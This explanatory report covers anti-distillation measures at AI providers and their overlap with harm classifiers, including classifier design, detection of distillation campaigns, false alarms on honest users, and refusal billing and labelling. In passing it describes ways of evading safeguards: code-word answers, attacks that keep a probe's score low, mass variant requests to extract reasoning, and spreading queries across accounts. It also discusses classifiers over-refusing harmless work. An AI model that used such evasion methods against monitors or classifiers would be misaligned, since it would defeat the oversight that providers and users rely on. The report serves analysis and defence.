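# How measures against AI model distillation affect safety classifiers

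## What are distillation and safety classifiers?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A safety classifier is an automated check that reads the exchange between a user and a model and blocks parts of it. The companies that sell access to the most capable language models, including Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI and Google, forbid competitors from distilling those models. They also run harm classifiers, which are safety classifiers meant to keep the models from helping with dangerous acts such as biological or cyber attacks. The two subjects are connected because a company can try to stop distillation at much the same points as it tries to stop harm, by refusing the request, cutting off the answer or closing the account.

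### How distillation works

The weights of a closed model, the billions of numbers set during training, stay on its owner's servers. Customers see only the text the model produces, but that text is enough to train another model on. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, objects to calling distillation "theft" because distilling a closed model doesn't involve breaking in to download the weights.

The work begins with prompts. A developer collects a large number of them, usually concentrated on the skill it wants to transfer, such as mathematics or writing software, sends them to the teacher and records the answers. It then fine-tunes the student on the recorded pairs, which means that it continues the training of an existing model on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Take a prompt x and a teacher's answer that consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on (a token is a word or part of a word).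 Training lowers the loss

L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token and the sum runs over the whole answer. The loss falls as the student gives the teacher's wording a higher probability. After enough pairs, the student answers new prompts of the same kind in much the way the teacher would.

Many current models write a reasoning trace, a text that works through the problem, before they answer. A student trained on these traces learns from the teacher's intermediate steps as well as its final answers. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes datasets that combine prompts, answers and traces, and lists the extraction of traces among the most urgent problems. A company that distils its own model can also train the student on the teacher's full range of probabilities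 for each next token, or on the teacher's internal states, whereas an outsider sees only the token that the teacher printed.

The teacher can also grade the student's answers instead of writing its own. It scores each answer against a rubric, and reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, then adjusts the student's weights to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude through fraudulent accounts, and listed grading tasks among the requests. The Frontier Model Forum describes another variant, in which a model called a discriminator learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student trains until the discriminator can no longer do so.

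It is not always clear whether one model is a distillation of another. In *The distillation panic*, an Interconnects essay, Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models, describes a developer who uses a GPT model to write a first batch of examples, then trains a small tool on them that turns PDFs into clean text. The developer uses the tool to produce a large amount of data and trains a new model from scratch on that data. Lambert asks whether the final model is a distillation of GPT, and leaves the question open.

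How much of the teacher's ability a student picks up depends partly on how many outputs the student's developer can obtain and how much computing power the developer has for training. The student does not get the teacher's classifiers, which run separately on the provider's servers. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a student trained for coding may pick up that skill but little, if any, of the teacher's safety training.

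### Who may distil what

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Large models are slow and expensive to run, so companies distil them into smaller ones that are faster and cheaper but keep most of the ability, or that can run on a phone. Anthropic says leading developers do this routinely. Even the American security agencies that accused six Chinese companies of large-scale copying in September 2026 described the technique itself as legitimate, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

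Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher model's owner forbids it, usually in the terms of service. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers own their outputs but may not use the service to build a competing product or train competing models. Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes is doing so. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement bars customers from using outputs to develop competing models, with exceptions for classifiers and similar tools that customers keep to themselves, and for fine-tuning on OpenAI's own service. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contain a similar ban.

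It is not always clear what counts as competing. On its help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, Anthropic allows customers to train summarisers, sentiment-analysis tools and the like, but not general-purpose chatbots. Yet its list of prohibited uses also includes "Using Outputs as training targets for models", with no qualification, which, read literally, would rule out summarisers too. Anthropic says it restricts these uses because models trained on Claude's outputs will lack Claude's safety measures, and because customers who build rivals this way are using Anthropic's investment against it.

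These clauses went largely unenforced for years, according to Interconnects, which describes one prominent case of restricted corporate accounts before the recent Chinese cases. The essay also quotes Elon Musk, who answered "Partly" in court when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

### How a harm classifier works

Models such as Claude are trained to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get an answer anyway. A harm classifier is a second barrier that works separately from the model's refusals. It reads text and returns a score, in effect an estimated probability that the text is harmful. It flags any text that scores above a threshold the operator chooses.

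Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content written in plain language. For example, recipes for mustard are allowed, but recipes for mustard gas are not (Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The researchers then used a language model without the usual safety training to write many prompts and answers of both kinds. They created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Finally, they fine-tuned language models to distinguish the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

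The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's prompt. The other read the answer as the model produced it and, after every token, estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. The system stopped the output as soon as one estimate passed the threshold. It could not reverse that decision, so it had many chances to stop a long, harmless answer by mistake.

In Anthropic's products, a flag ends the response. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that the customer's software receives the stop reason "refusal" with a category and an explanation, and can then retry the request on a fallback model. If the refusal comes partway through an answer, customers should discard the part already received. Anthropic also suggested in 2025 that it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and investigate them.

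Raising a classifier's threshold reduces the number of legitimate requests it flags but lets more harmful ones through. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags 9 of the harmful requests and 50 of the 9,990 legitimate ones. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that are flagged, here 50 in 9,990, or 0.5%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 9 in 59, or 15%. A classifier that wrongly flags only one legitimate request in 200 can therefore be wrong about most of the requests it flags, because legitimate requests are so much more common. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.8, the classifier might flag 7 harmful requests and 10 legitimate ones. The false positive rate drops to 0.1% and precision rises to 41%, but three harmful requests now get through instead of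 one.

Anthropic met this trade-off with its first prototype, which withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attack but refused too many harmless questions to be practical. The improved version of 2025 cut the success rate of a set of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Sharma and colleagues reported that it increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. The increase in refusals is uncertain. It amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic reported that it was not statistically significant.

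### The two-stage successor

Attackers found ways around a system that used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer. For example, they could have the model answer in code words, so that the answer looked harmless without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore introduced a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. It resisted attacks better than the pair it replaced, but took 50% more compute to run.

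To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues first run a much lighter check called a linear probe. It uses the language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes at every layer as it processes text and normally discards after use. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and turns the sum into a score. This adds very little computation because the model has already produced the activations. In a worked example with open models, they count about 377,000 operations per token for a probe and about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Their system also averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single high score does not trigger it.

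The probe screens all traffic. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45, and refuses only if the combined score is high. A false alarm from the probe therefore adds a little computing but doesn't cause a refusal, so the probe's threshold can be low. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing for the whole system at roughly 1%.

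An attack that keeps the lightweight check's score low never reaches the stronger classifier. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* had identified this weakness in earlier experiments with probes. In practice, the combination has held up well so far. Over about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability and no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight of the test's dangerous questions.

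Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. They used a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of those exchanges.

In the paper, the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged, including harmful ones, although Anthropic presents it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Harmful queries are presumably rare, so the false positive rate can hardly be much above 0.05%, but the figure doesn't measure precision. The paper's own comparison shows an improvement of about a third, from the 0.073% of queries flagged by a last-generation system. Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop from the original system instead uses the previous year's figure of 0.38 points, which came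 from a different sample of traffic. Two intermediate designs flagged fewer queries than the final one, 0.036% and 0.038%, but they needed far more compute and testers broke them more often.

### Four families of anti-distillation measure

An anti-distillation measure is anything a provider does to detect, block or spoil unauthorised distillation. Some measures monitor accounts and traffic. Anthropic, for example, has built classifiers and behavioural fingerprints to find patterns of large-scale copying and groups of accounts that act together. Providers also block individual requests, which is where the overlap with harm classifiers is clearest. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists attempts to extract the model's reasoning and requests for help with competing models as refusal categories, alongside dangerous biology. Providers can also hide the reasoning trace or show only a summary,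 so that the text most useful for training never leaves their servers. They can also alter the model's outputs to make them worse training data, or add a watermark, a statistical pattern that can later reveal the outputs' origin.

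## How do labs detect distillation, and who else looks like a distiller?

Most public information about detection comes from AI companies' accounts of distillation campaigns they stopped. These accounts show which signals investigators look for, but include little about honest customers whose traffic has the same signals.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

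Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. The accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods, and investigators used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the company. Anthropic attributed another 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, which used hundreds of accounts of various types. The variety made the accounts harder to link, but the request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax based on metadata and signs in the infrastructure, and checked the timing of the traffic against MiniMax's public product roadmap. This campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

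Anthropic said it was highly confident in all three attributions and that industry partners had seen some of the same actors. It described its evidence but published none of the metadata or payment records, so outsiders can't check it. Metadata that leads to named employees would be strong evidence, but a match with a product roadmap is weaker because many developers release models at around the same time. When American security agencies made similar accusations in September, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the claims had no factual or legal basis, eSecurity Planet reported.

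Anthropic's later figures are much larger. In a June letter to two US senators, it blamed actors linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab for more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, or roughly 800 each. Anthropic also attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot for the same three months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek for 14 days in July. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes a campaign against Google's Gemini with just over 100,000 requests. Anthropic counted the exchanges it observed, so its totals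 do not show how much of the text the companies trained on.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Reasoning Extraction Campaign Linked to Moonshot AI Associates* (2026), the activity began at a low level on 1 July and jumped on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users made 16,000 attempts that followed a common pattern. OpenAI then found related prompts from more than 15,000 users, and had stopped the campaign by 28 July. An average of about four attempts per user would hardly stand out as high volume, so OpenAI presumably detected the campaign by the pattern in the prompts.

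OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. It said it was unclear whether all of the activity was related, and it cited no technical evidence for the attribution (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). The company told Johnson that it was withholding further details for security reasons. The 15,000 figure therefore counts users whose prompts resembled one another. OpenAI has not shown that all of them worked for Moonshot, or even that they were all distillers.

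### What gives a campaign away

A single distillation request often looks like an ordinary request. Anthropic gives an example that approximates prompts it saw repeatedly. It begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and asks for insights based on real data, with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any analyst might send that prompt, but Anthropic treats it as suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

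Distillation requires many narrowly focused prompts because the student model needs many examples of the skills it lacks. In the campaigns Anthropic described, these skills were mostly coding, using software tools and multi-step reasoning. Writing so many prompts by hand would be slow, so distillers use software to generate them from templates, which makes them repetitive.

If fifty accounts pay with the same card, or start and stop work at the same moment, one operator is probably dividing a job among them. Anthropic has also built a classifier to detect prompts meant to make Claude write out its reasoning for use as training data. DeepSeek, for example, had Claude imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it down step by step.

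Distillers often buy access from proxy services, which resell Claude to people who can't open accounts themselves. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Banning its accounts one at a time would achieve little, because the operators replace them. Anthropic reported that Alibaba first used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, then quickly moved its traffic to another pool when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic therefore now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before banning them, so that it can act against all of them together.

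### Comparing queries with normal use

Researchers worked on this problem before current language models existed. Juuti and colleagues designed *PRADA* (2018), an early and influential detector, to protect neural networks against copying. It tracks each customer's queries and raises an alarm when their distribution departs from that of normal customers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes two successors. QUEEN tracks how sensitive a customer's queries are and distorts the model's outputs once that sensitivity crosses a threshold. D-ADD measures how far each account's queries differ from the usual distribution.

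All of these methods judge one account at a time, so a distiller can defeat them by spreading its prompts across many accounts. A distiller that wanted answers to a million prompts within a month would have to send more than 33,000 requests a day from a single account, but only about seven a day from each of 5,000 accounts, which is fewer than many ordinary users send. Each account would also supply too few queries for a detector to estimate their distribution well.

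A detector can instead pool the queries of many accounts. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, collect 1,500 queries at a time and convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that queries about similar things have similar numbers. They then compare the new batch with past traffic, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

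MMD² = (average similarity within the new batch) + (average similarity within past traffic) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

If the new queries come from the same mix of topics as the old ones, these terms roughly cancel. If many of the new queries cluster on an unusual topic, they resemble one another more than they resemble past traffic, and the result rises. To set the alarm threshold, Liu and colleagues compare batches of normal traffic with one another many times and choose a value that only 5% of the comparisons exceed. This requires no examples of real attacks.

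In their tests, the detector flagged every batch made up entirely of attack queries and 59% of batches in which only 5% of the queries were attacks. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of normal batches. A version of PRADA that they adapted to the same batches flagged 78% of the pure attack batches and 19% of the 5% batches, and had more false alarms. The comparison is a little unfair to PRADA, because its designers built it for individual customers. Most of the normal queries came from fixed research datasets, whereas real users' interests change from week to week.

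The same statistic did much worse on real traffic. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested it on WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, treating each internet address as an account. The statistic raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks, although Khilar had set the threshold for a false alarm rate of 1%.

Khilar studied what a provider can learn from queries alone when it has failed to link accounts through payments, networks or devices. He simulated campaigns in which 50 accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week, with no account sending more than a typical user. Methods that scored accounts individually caught almost none of these campaigns. His most robust detector builds a topic profile of each account, ignoring how strongly the account favours its topics, and looks for groups of accounts whose profiles differ from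 normal traffic in the same direction. Khilar fixed the detector's settings and then ran it on 17 later weeks of data. It caught campaigns built from a maths dataset in every week, and at least half of those that the distiller had diluted with ordinary messages. It raised false alarms in at most about 2% of weeks.

These results probably overstate how well the detector would work on a real service. The distiller's accounts made up between 14% and 50% of all accounts in the tests, whereas 50 accounts on a service with 100,000 would make up 0.05%. When the distiller's share fell to 2.5% or below, none of the detectors was both sensitive and reliable. However, evading detection made distillation less effective. Khilar trained a small student model on what each campaign would have collected, and campaigns that escaped every detector gave the student at most 42% of the improvement that a detectable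 campaign did. This estimate is based on one small student and one maths test, so the loss could be quite different for a large company.

Some distillers also have access to real users' queries. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 accounts, and had kept at least some of the answers for training. The accounts averaged about six requests each per day, written by people who thought they were using Moonshot's model. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The provider can't detect such a purchase from its traffic, which contains only the original users' requests.

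Khilar also shows mathematically why such cases are hard. Suppose that in any given week there is a probability π that a group of honest accounts behaves exactly as the campaign does. If the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, a detector that looks only at queries can catch the campaign with probability at most α/π, because catching it more often would also mean flagging the honest group more often. For example, if π is 20% and α is 1%, the detector can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time.

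### Four honest users

Groups of honest users can also look coordinated. Hundreds of students submit the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send templated prompts from several accounts. Khilar argues that a monitor can detect a distillation campaign only if it stands out more than the most distinctive group of honest users.

The table shows four kinds of honest user and which of the five signals each would probably trigger. Khilar tested the benchmark team's case. The entries for the other three are inferences from how such people work.

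| User | Volume | Repetition | Narrow focus | Shared payment | Synchronised timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark team | High during a test | Same template for every question | Often one subject | Likely, if it has several accounts | Yes, the questions go out together |
| Red team | High | Many variants of one prompt | One weakness at a time | Likely, if it has several accounts | Sometimes |
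| Company generating data | High | Same instructions in every request | The product's own task | Yes | Yes, if it schedules jobs |
| Student | Low | Classmates send the same problems | One course | Yes, if the university pays | Before deadlines |

Benchmark teams, which measure how well a model answers a fixed set of test questions, can look like distillers. Khilar simulated honest teams that ran GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from three or ten accounts. In his first round of tests, they set off one of his detectors in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did. In the later weeks, his most robust detector flagged the ten-account team every time and the three-account team about a third of the time. He concludes that the method detects coordinated changes of topic, whatever the reason for them. Timing would not show that such a team is honest either, because benchmark teams hurry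 to test new models, which looks much like MiniMax's switch to the new Claude within a day.

A red team attacks a model to find its weaknesses before someone else exploits them. Anthropic describes a distiller that sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find which would expose Claude's reasoning. A red team testing the same protection could send a very similar set of requests. The two would differ only afterwards, when the distiller used the successful techniques on a large scale and the red team wrote a report.

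A company that generates data for its own product is perhaps the hardest of the four to tell from a distiller. The data-analyst prompt in Anthropic's example could easily be the fixed instructions of an analytics product, which the developer's software attaches to every customer's request. A company that wants examples to train a small tool that Anthropic permits, such as a sentiment classifier, also sends thousands of nearly identical prompts. Its requests may look just like those of a company training a forbidden chatbot, because the training happens later, on the customer's own computers.

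Khilar's more active test wouldn't help this company much. He suggests slowing down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulation, this caught every campaign that reassigned its work. But businesses also keep backup accounts so that their service continues when one fails, and an honest team with such backups set off the test in 82% to 98% of runs. The slowdown would also harm any honest customer in the group before the provider knew the result.

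Students in the same class can look like distillers when a provider analyses their accounts together, which providers do to catch campaigns spread across many accounts. Each student sends few requests, so a detector that examined one account alone would probably find nothing odd. But if thirty students paste the same statistics exercise on the same evening from one campus network, their combined requests are repetitive, narrow and synchronised. Many of them will also ask for the reasoning step by step, because they need to learn it.

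Evidence about identity would help all four users. Payment records can link a hundred accounts to one university or to one distiller, and a provider that knows whose accounts they are has less need to guess from the prompts. In February, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations because fraudsters used these routes most often. The change covers the student, many red teams, and young companies that build products on Claude. Anthropic did not say what the stricter checks involve or how many honest applicants have failed them.

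### Bans and appeals

When Anthropic is confident that a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks the requests and bans the associated accounts. In its September report, Anthropic says its systems can also ask users to verify their identity after signs of possible abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country. It bans users who fail to do so. OpenAI also banned accounts after the July campaign and tightened its controls on new sign-ups.

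These rules put some honest people at risk even if they never send an unusual prompt. Anthropic says that proxy services often use stolen API keys, the passwords a customer's software uses to identify itself. The distiller's requests then appear to come from a legitimate company, which may learn of the theft only when its service stops. Human review could catch such cases, as well as the benchmark team's. Khilar recommends human review before any enforcement, and treats an alarm as a list of accounts for a person to examine. Anthropic doesn't explain in either of its disclosures how much of this work people do, or how confident it must be before it bans an account.

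They don't describe an appeal route for customers banned as distillers either. Such customers may be able to use the ordinary process for suspended accounts, but Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it has restored after a mistaken accusation. There seems to be no well-documented public case of a benchmark team, red team, company or student losing an account this way. Such mistakes may be rare, or the people affected may not know why they lost access or may prefer not to announce that a provider accused them of fraud.

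## Why do commercial limits and harm limits return the same refusal?

Providers can also block a single request without acting against the account. Anthropic has published the clearest description of this in the documentation for its API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to Claude. The API returns the stop reason "refusal" whether a classifier blocks a request over biological weapons or over competing AI models, and only the category differs.

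### Five categories, one refusal

Anthropic attributes all five refusal categories to "safety classifiers", but two have a commercial or contractual basis. Anthropic bases "frontier_llm" on its commercial terms. It bases "reasoning_extraction" on its terms of service, which restrict reverse engineering and duplicating model outputs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

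| Category | What it covers | Charge for a refusal before any output | Recommended fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | Cyber harm, such as malware or exploits | No | Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026; current choice unpublished |
| "bio" | Biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes | Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026; current choice unpublished |
| "frontier_llm" | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes | Not published |
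| "reasoning_extraction" | Requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning | Yes | None |
| "general_harms" | Other areas of the usage policy | No | Not published |

Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger four of the five refusal categories, but it gives no such warning for "reasoning_extraction". If a refusal fits none of the five, its category is empty.

The five categories share a stop reason but appear to come from more than one classifier. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, tell developers that the category shows which classifier blocked the request. The categories share everything that follows the decision, including the response format, the fallback system and the billing rules.

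### How the commercial categories joined

The API's filters first targeted catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* describes filters against long, end-to-end work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic first documented the category field, on 28 May 2026, it named only two values, "cyber" and "bio". It added "reasoning_extraction" on 9 June, with the launch of Claude Fable 5. A third-party summary from about 11 June, spokes-wiki's *Claude API* (2026), also lists "frontier_llm". Anthropic added "general_harms" later.

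Anthropic doesn't explain why it put commercial limits into this system, but convenience is a plausible reason. Customers had already written software that checks for the "refusal" stop reason, and Anthropic says it is consolidating the handling of refusals around it. Ordinary error codes also don't suit streamed answers, because the server reports success when the answer begins and can't change that to an error if a classifier stops the text partway through.

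But neither reason required the word "refusal". A separate stop reason for breaches of the commercial terms would have worked just as well in the middle of an answer. Anthropic also handles at least one other legal restriction differently, returning a 400 error when a request fails its copyright check. The shared refusal therefore looks like a design choice, but nothing in the documentation shows that Anthropic meant to present commercial limits as safety measures.

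### One request through the system

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on Claude Fable 5.1. The agent's instructions require every answer in JSON, with one field for the new code and another called "reasoning", so that a human reviewer can see why the agent made each change. Anthropic lists this kind of field among the common causes of a "reasoning_extraction" refusal. A tool description can also cause the refusal, so the agent's user may have typed nothing unusual.

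The classifier flags the request before Claude writes anything, so the API returns a refusal with no text from the model. The HTTP status code is 200, which means success, so a monitoring system that only counts errors doesn't record the refusal. Sending the same request to the same model again usually produces another refusal.

The refusal is final if the company has set up no fallback. Since July, customers have also been able to choose a "default" setting, which makes the API retry the request on the model Anthropic recommends for the category. It recommends no model for "reasoning_extraction", so the refusal stands. Anthropic tells customers to change the prompt, for example by asking for a short explanation of the result or the evidence behind it. They can also ask the API for its own summary of the reasoning.

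Anthropic doesn't say why it recommends no fallback for this category. For biology and cyber attacks, a less capable model can give less dangerous help, so sending the request to one reduces the risk. A less capable model's reasoning could still be useful to a distiller, which may be why Anthropic treats the category differently.

The company can instead choose up to three fallback models itself. Anthropic documents no exception for "reasoning_extraction", so if the company has chosen Claude Opus 4.8, that model would presumably receive the request next. If it answers, the response shows which model wrote the text, and a marker records the switch and the category that caused it. When a classifier intervenes partway through a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text already written.

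For about an hour afterwards, the API may send requests in the same conversation straight to Opus 4.8, which saves the company from paying for a refusal from Fable 5.1 at every turn. To recognise the conversation, the API stores a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the earlier messages) rather than the messages themselves. This routing is not guaranteed, so Fable 5.1 may get another request at any time.

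During that hour, the weaker model can also receive tasks that no classifier would flag. If the agent's next job is to correct a date format, Opus 4.8 probably does that too. These later answers carry no marker of a switch, because no model declined anything on that turn, so the company can find them only by checking the model's name and the usage record. As Bricken and colleagues explain, only the subagent that received the refusal moves to the fallback, so an agent that divides its work among subagents may run on two models at once.

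### From free refusals to paid ones

The same coding agent would have had less difficulty in June. The guide by Bricken and colleagues, which Anthropic published on the day Claude Fable 5 came out, describes blocks for cyber attacks, biology and the extraction of reasoning. Customers paid nothing for a block that came before any output, and those who had set up the fallback got an answer from Opus 4.8 after any of the three, including reasoning extraction. Bricken and colleagues called the safeguards deliberately conservative and warned that they would sometimes stop harmless technical work.

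On 2 June, a week before the launch, Anthropic stopped charging for refusals that came before any output. According to spokes-wiki, these refusals didn't count towards a customer's rate limit either, the cap on how much a customer may send in a given time. They now count towards it in every category. On 24 September, Anthropic also resumed charging for them in the "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction" categories. It charges the normal price of the model that received the request, and if a fallback model then answers, the customer pays for both attempts. Anthropic had always charged for refusals partway through an answer, whatever the category.

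Anthropic charges for refused requests in order to "disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". Someone looking for a wording that gets past a classifier has to send many versions, and the classifier refuses most of them. Without the charge, most of those attempts would be free.

The charge is probably a weak deterrent for a well-funded distiller. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens. At that price, the distiller that sent 12,000 different requests to find a way to get Claude's reasoning would have paid about $120, assuming each request had 1,000 tokens and was refused. A company that trains its own models can afford this, and if a distiller used a stolen API key, the key's owner would pay. The rate limit may be more effective because it slows the search regardless of who pays.

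Honest customers also pay for refusals. A coding agent resends the whole conversation at each step, so a refusal at 100,000 tokens costs up to $1, though less if Anthropic's servers have cached the earlier text. A bug that resends the refused request 500 times overnight could cost $500.

Anthropic says it charges in these three categories because it measures "low volumes of false positives" there. But if a classifier rarely blocks anything, half of its refusals could be mistakes and the volume would still be low. Anthropic announced the charge without giving figures for the volume of false positives or the share of refusals they make up.

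The billing rule doesn't separate harm limits from commercial ones. Anthropic charges for refusals in biology and the two commercial categories but not for cyber attack refusals, presumably because the cyber classifier blocks more legitimate work. If Anthropic mainly wanted to make its commercial limits expensive to test, it would have had little reason to charge for biology refusals.

### What happens to the statistics

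Many programs that use Claude check only the stop reason. The library documented in docs.rs' *Enum StopReason* has a single value for all refusals, described as "Refusal due to safety policy". A sample program in Anthropic's *Stop reasons* also checks only for "refusal" and prints that the model declined the request. Software that ignores the refusal's category in this way records a commercial block as a safety refusal.

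Suppose a company sends 100,000 requests in a month and gets 200 refusals: 50 for cyber attacks, 30 for biology, 20 for competing models and 100 for the extraction of reasoning. Without the categories, it would conclude that safety rules blocked 0.2% of its requests. Only 80 refusals, or 0.08% of requests, concerned harm. If the company then adds a "reasoning" field to one of its templates, extraction refusals might rise to 400 and the total to 500. Dangerous requests would seem to have more than doubled, although nothing about the company's users had changed.

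The opposite mistake, missing a real increase in biology refusals, is more serious. If these refusals doubled from 30 to 60 in the following month, the total would rise from 500 to 530. Few people would look into a 6% increase, and a user seriously seeking help with a biological weapon could go unnoticed. Similarly, researchers who compare how cautious models are by counting every refusal would credit a model with preventing harm each time its classifier blocked ordinary machine learning work.

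The category label fixes most of this if the software saves it. A company can then count harm refusals separately and respond to each kind of refusal appropriately, for instance by rewriting a template or investigating a user. Customers can also see from the label that a limit exists, whereas the measure of June 2026 weakened some of Claude Fable 5's answers without notice.

The label shows which classifier blocked a request but not whether the classifier was right, and it is empty for some refusals. It also doesn't cover most of the hour after a fallback. If one refusal sends a conversation to Opus 4.8 and the conversation continues there for 40 more turns, the company's records contain one refusal and 41 answers from the weaker model. Anthropic therefore advises customers to log each refusal and each answer from a fallback model as separate events.

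Anthropic's descriptions of refusals by Claude itself, rather than by a classifier, have also been inconsistent. In June, Bricken and colleagues wrote that these had the stop reason "refusal" too. Anthropic's current documentation says that they arrive as ordinary text. Anyone counting refusals over all of 2026 would need to know which description was true at each point, because Claude's refusals could make up a large part of the total.

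### How OpenAI and Google label the same blocks

OpenAI's labels have been less informative about distillation. In September 2025, a customer who used OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, asked on a support forum why Microsoft had restricted the account. The post, *Tracking ID Q_3X-BQ0 and Incident ID 690203503* (Powell, 2025), reproduces Microsoft's notice, which contains two sample errors. One is for a "chain-of-thought distillation violation", an attempt to extract the model's reasoning, and the other is for a "biosecurity violation". Both have the code "invalid_prompt" and the same error type.

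The two messages differ only in their wording. The biology message mentions safety and links to OpenAI's policy on biology. The distillation message refers to a possible breach of the usage policy and links to advice on writing prompts, without mentioning distillation or reasoning. A program would have to search the message text to tell the two apart. Microsoft's notice also groups both limits together as safeguards against "security exploits".

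The customer hadn't changed any prompts recently and didn't know which one had caused the problem. Microsoft was slowing the account's requests and gave the customer 24 hours to correct the behaviour before taking further action. A forum moderator later passed on advice to remove phrases such as "explain your reasoning" and said that service would return on 9 October, almost two weeks after the post. Azure's ordinary content filter is more helpful because its error shows which category of content triggered the filter, according to Microsoft's *Default safety policies*.

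OpenAI's API has returned the same "invalid_prompt" error. In *Your prompt was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy*, a user of the reasoning model o1-mini reports receiving it for a prompt that worked on GPT-4o, a model without hidden reasoning. The code doesn't reliably indicate a policy block. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026) records that a fault in its service caused a rise in these errors on 29 July 2026. A count of "invalid_prompt" errors could therefore include refusals over distillation, refusals over biology and technical failures.

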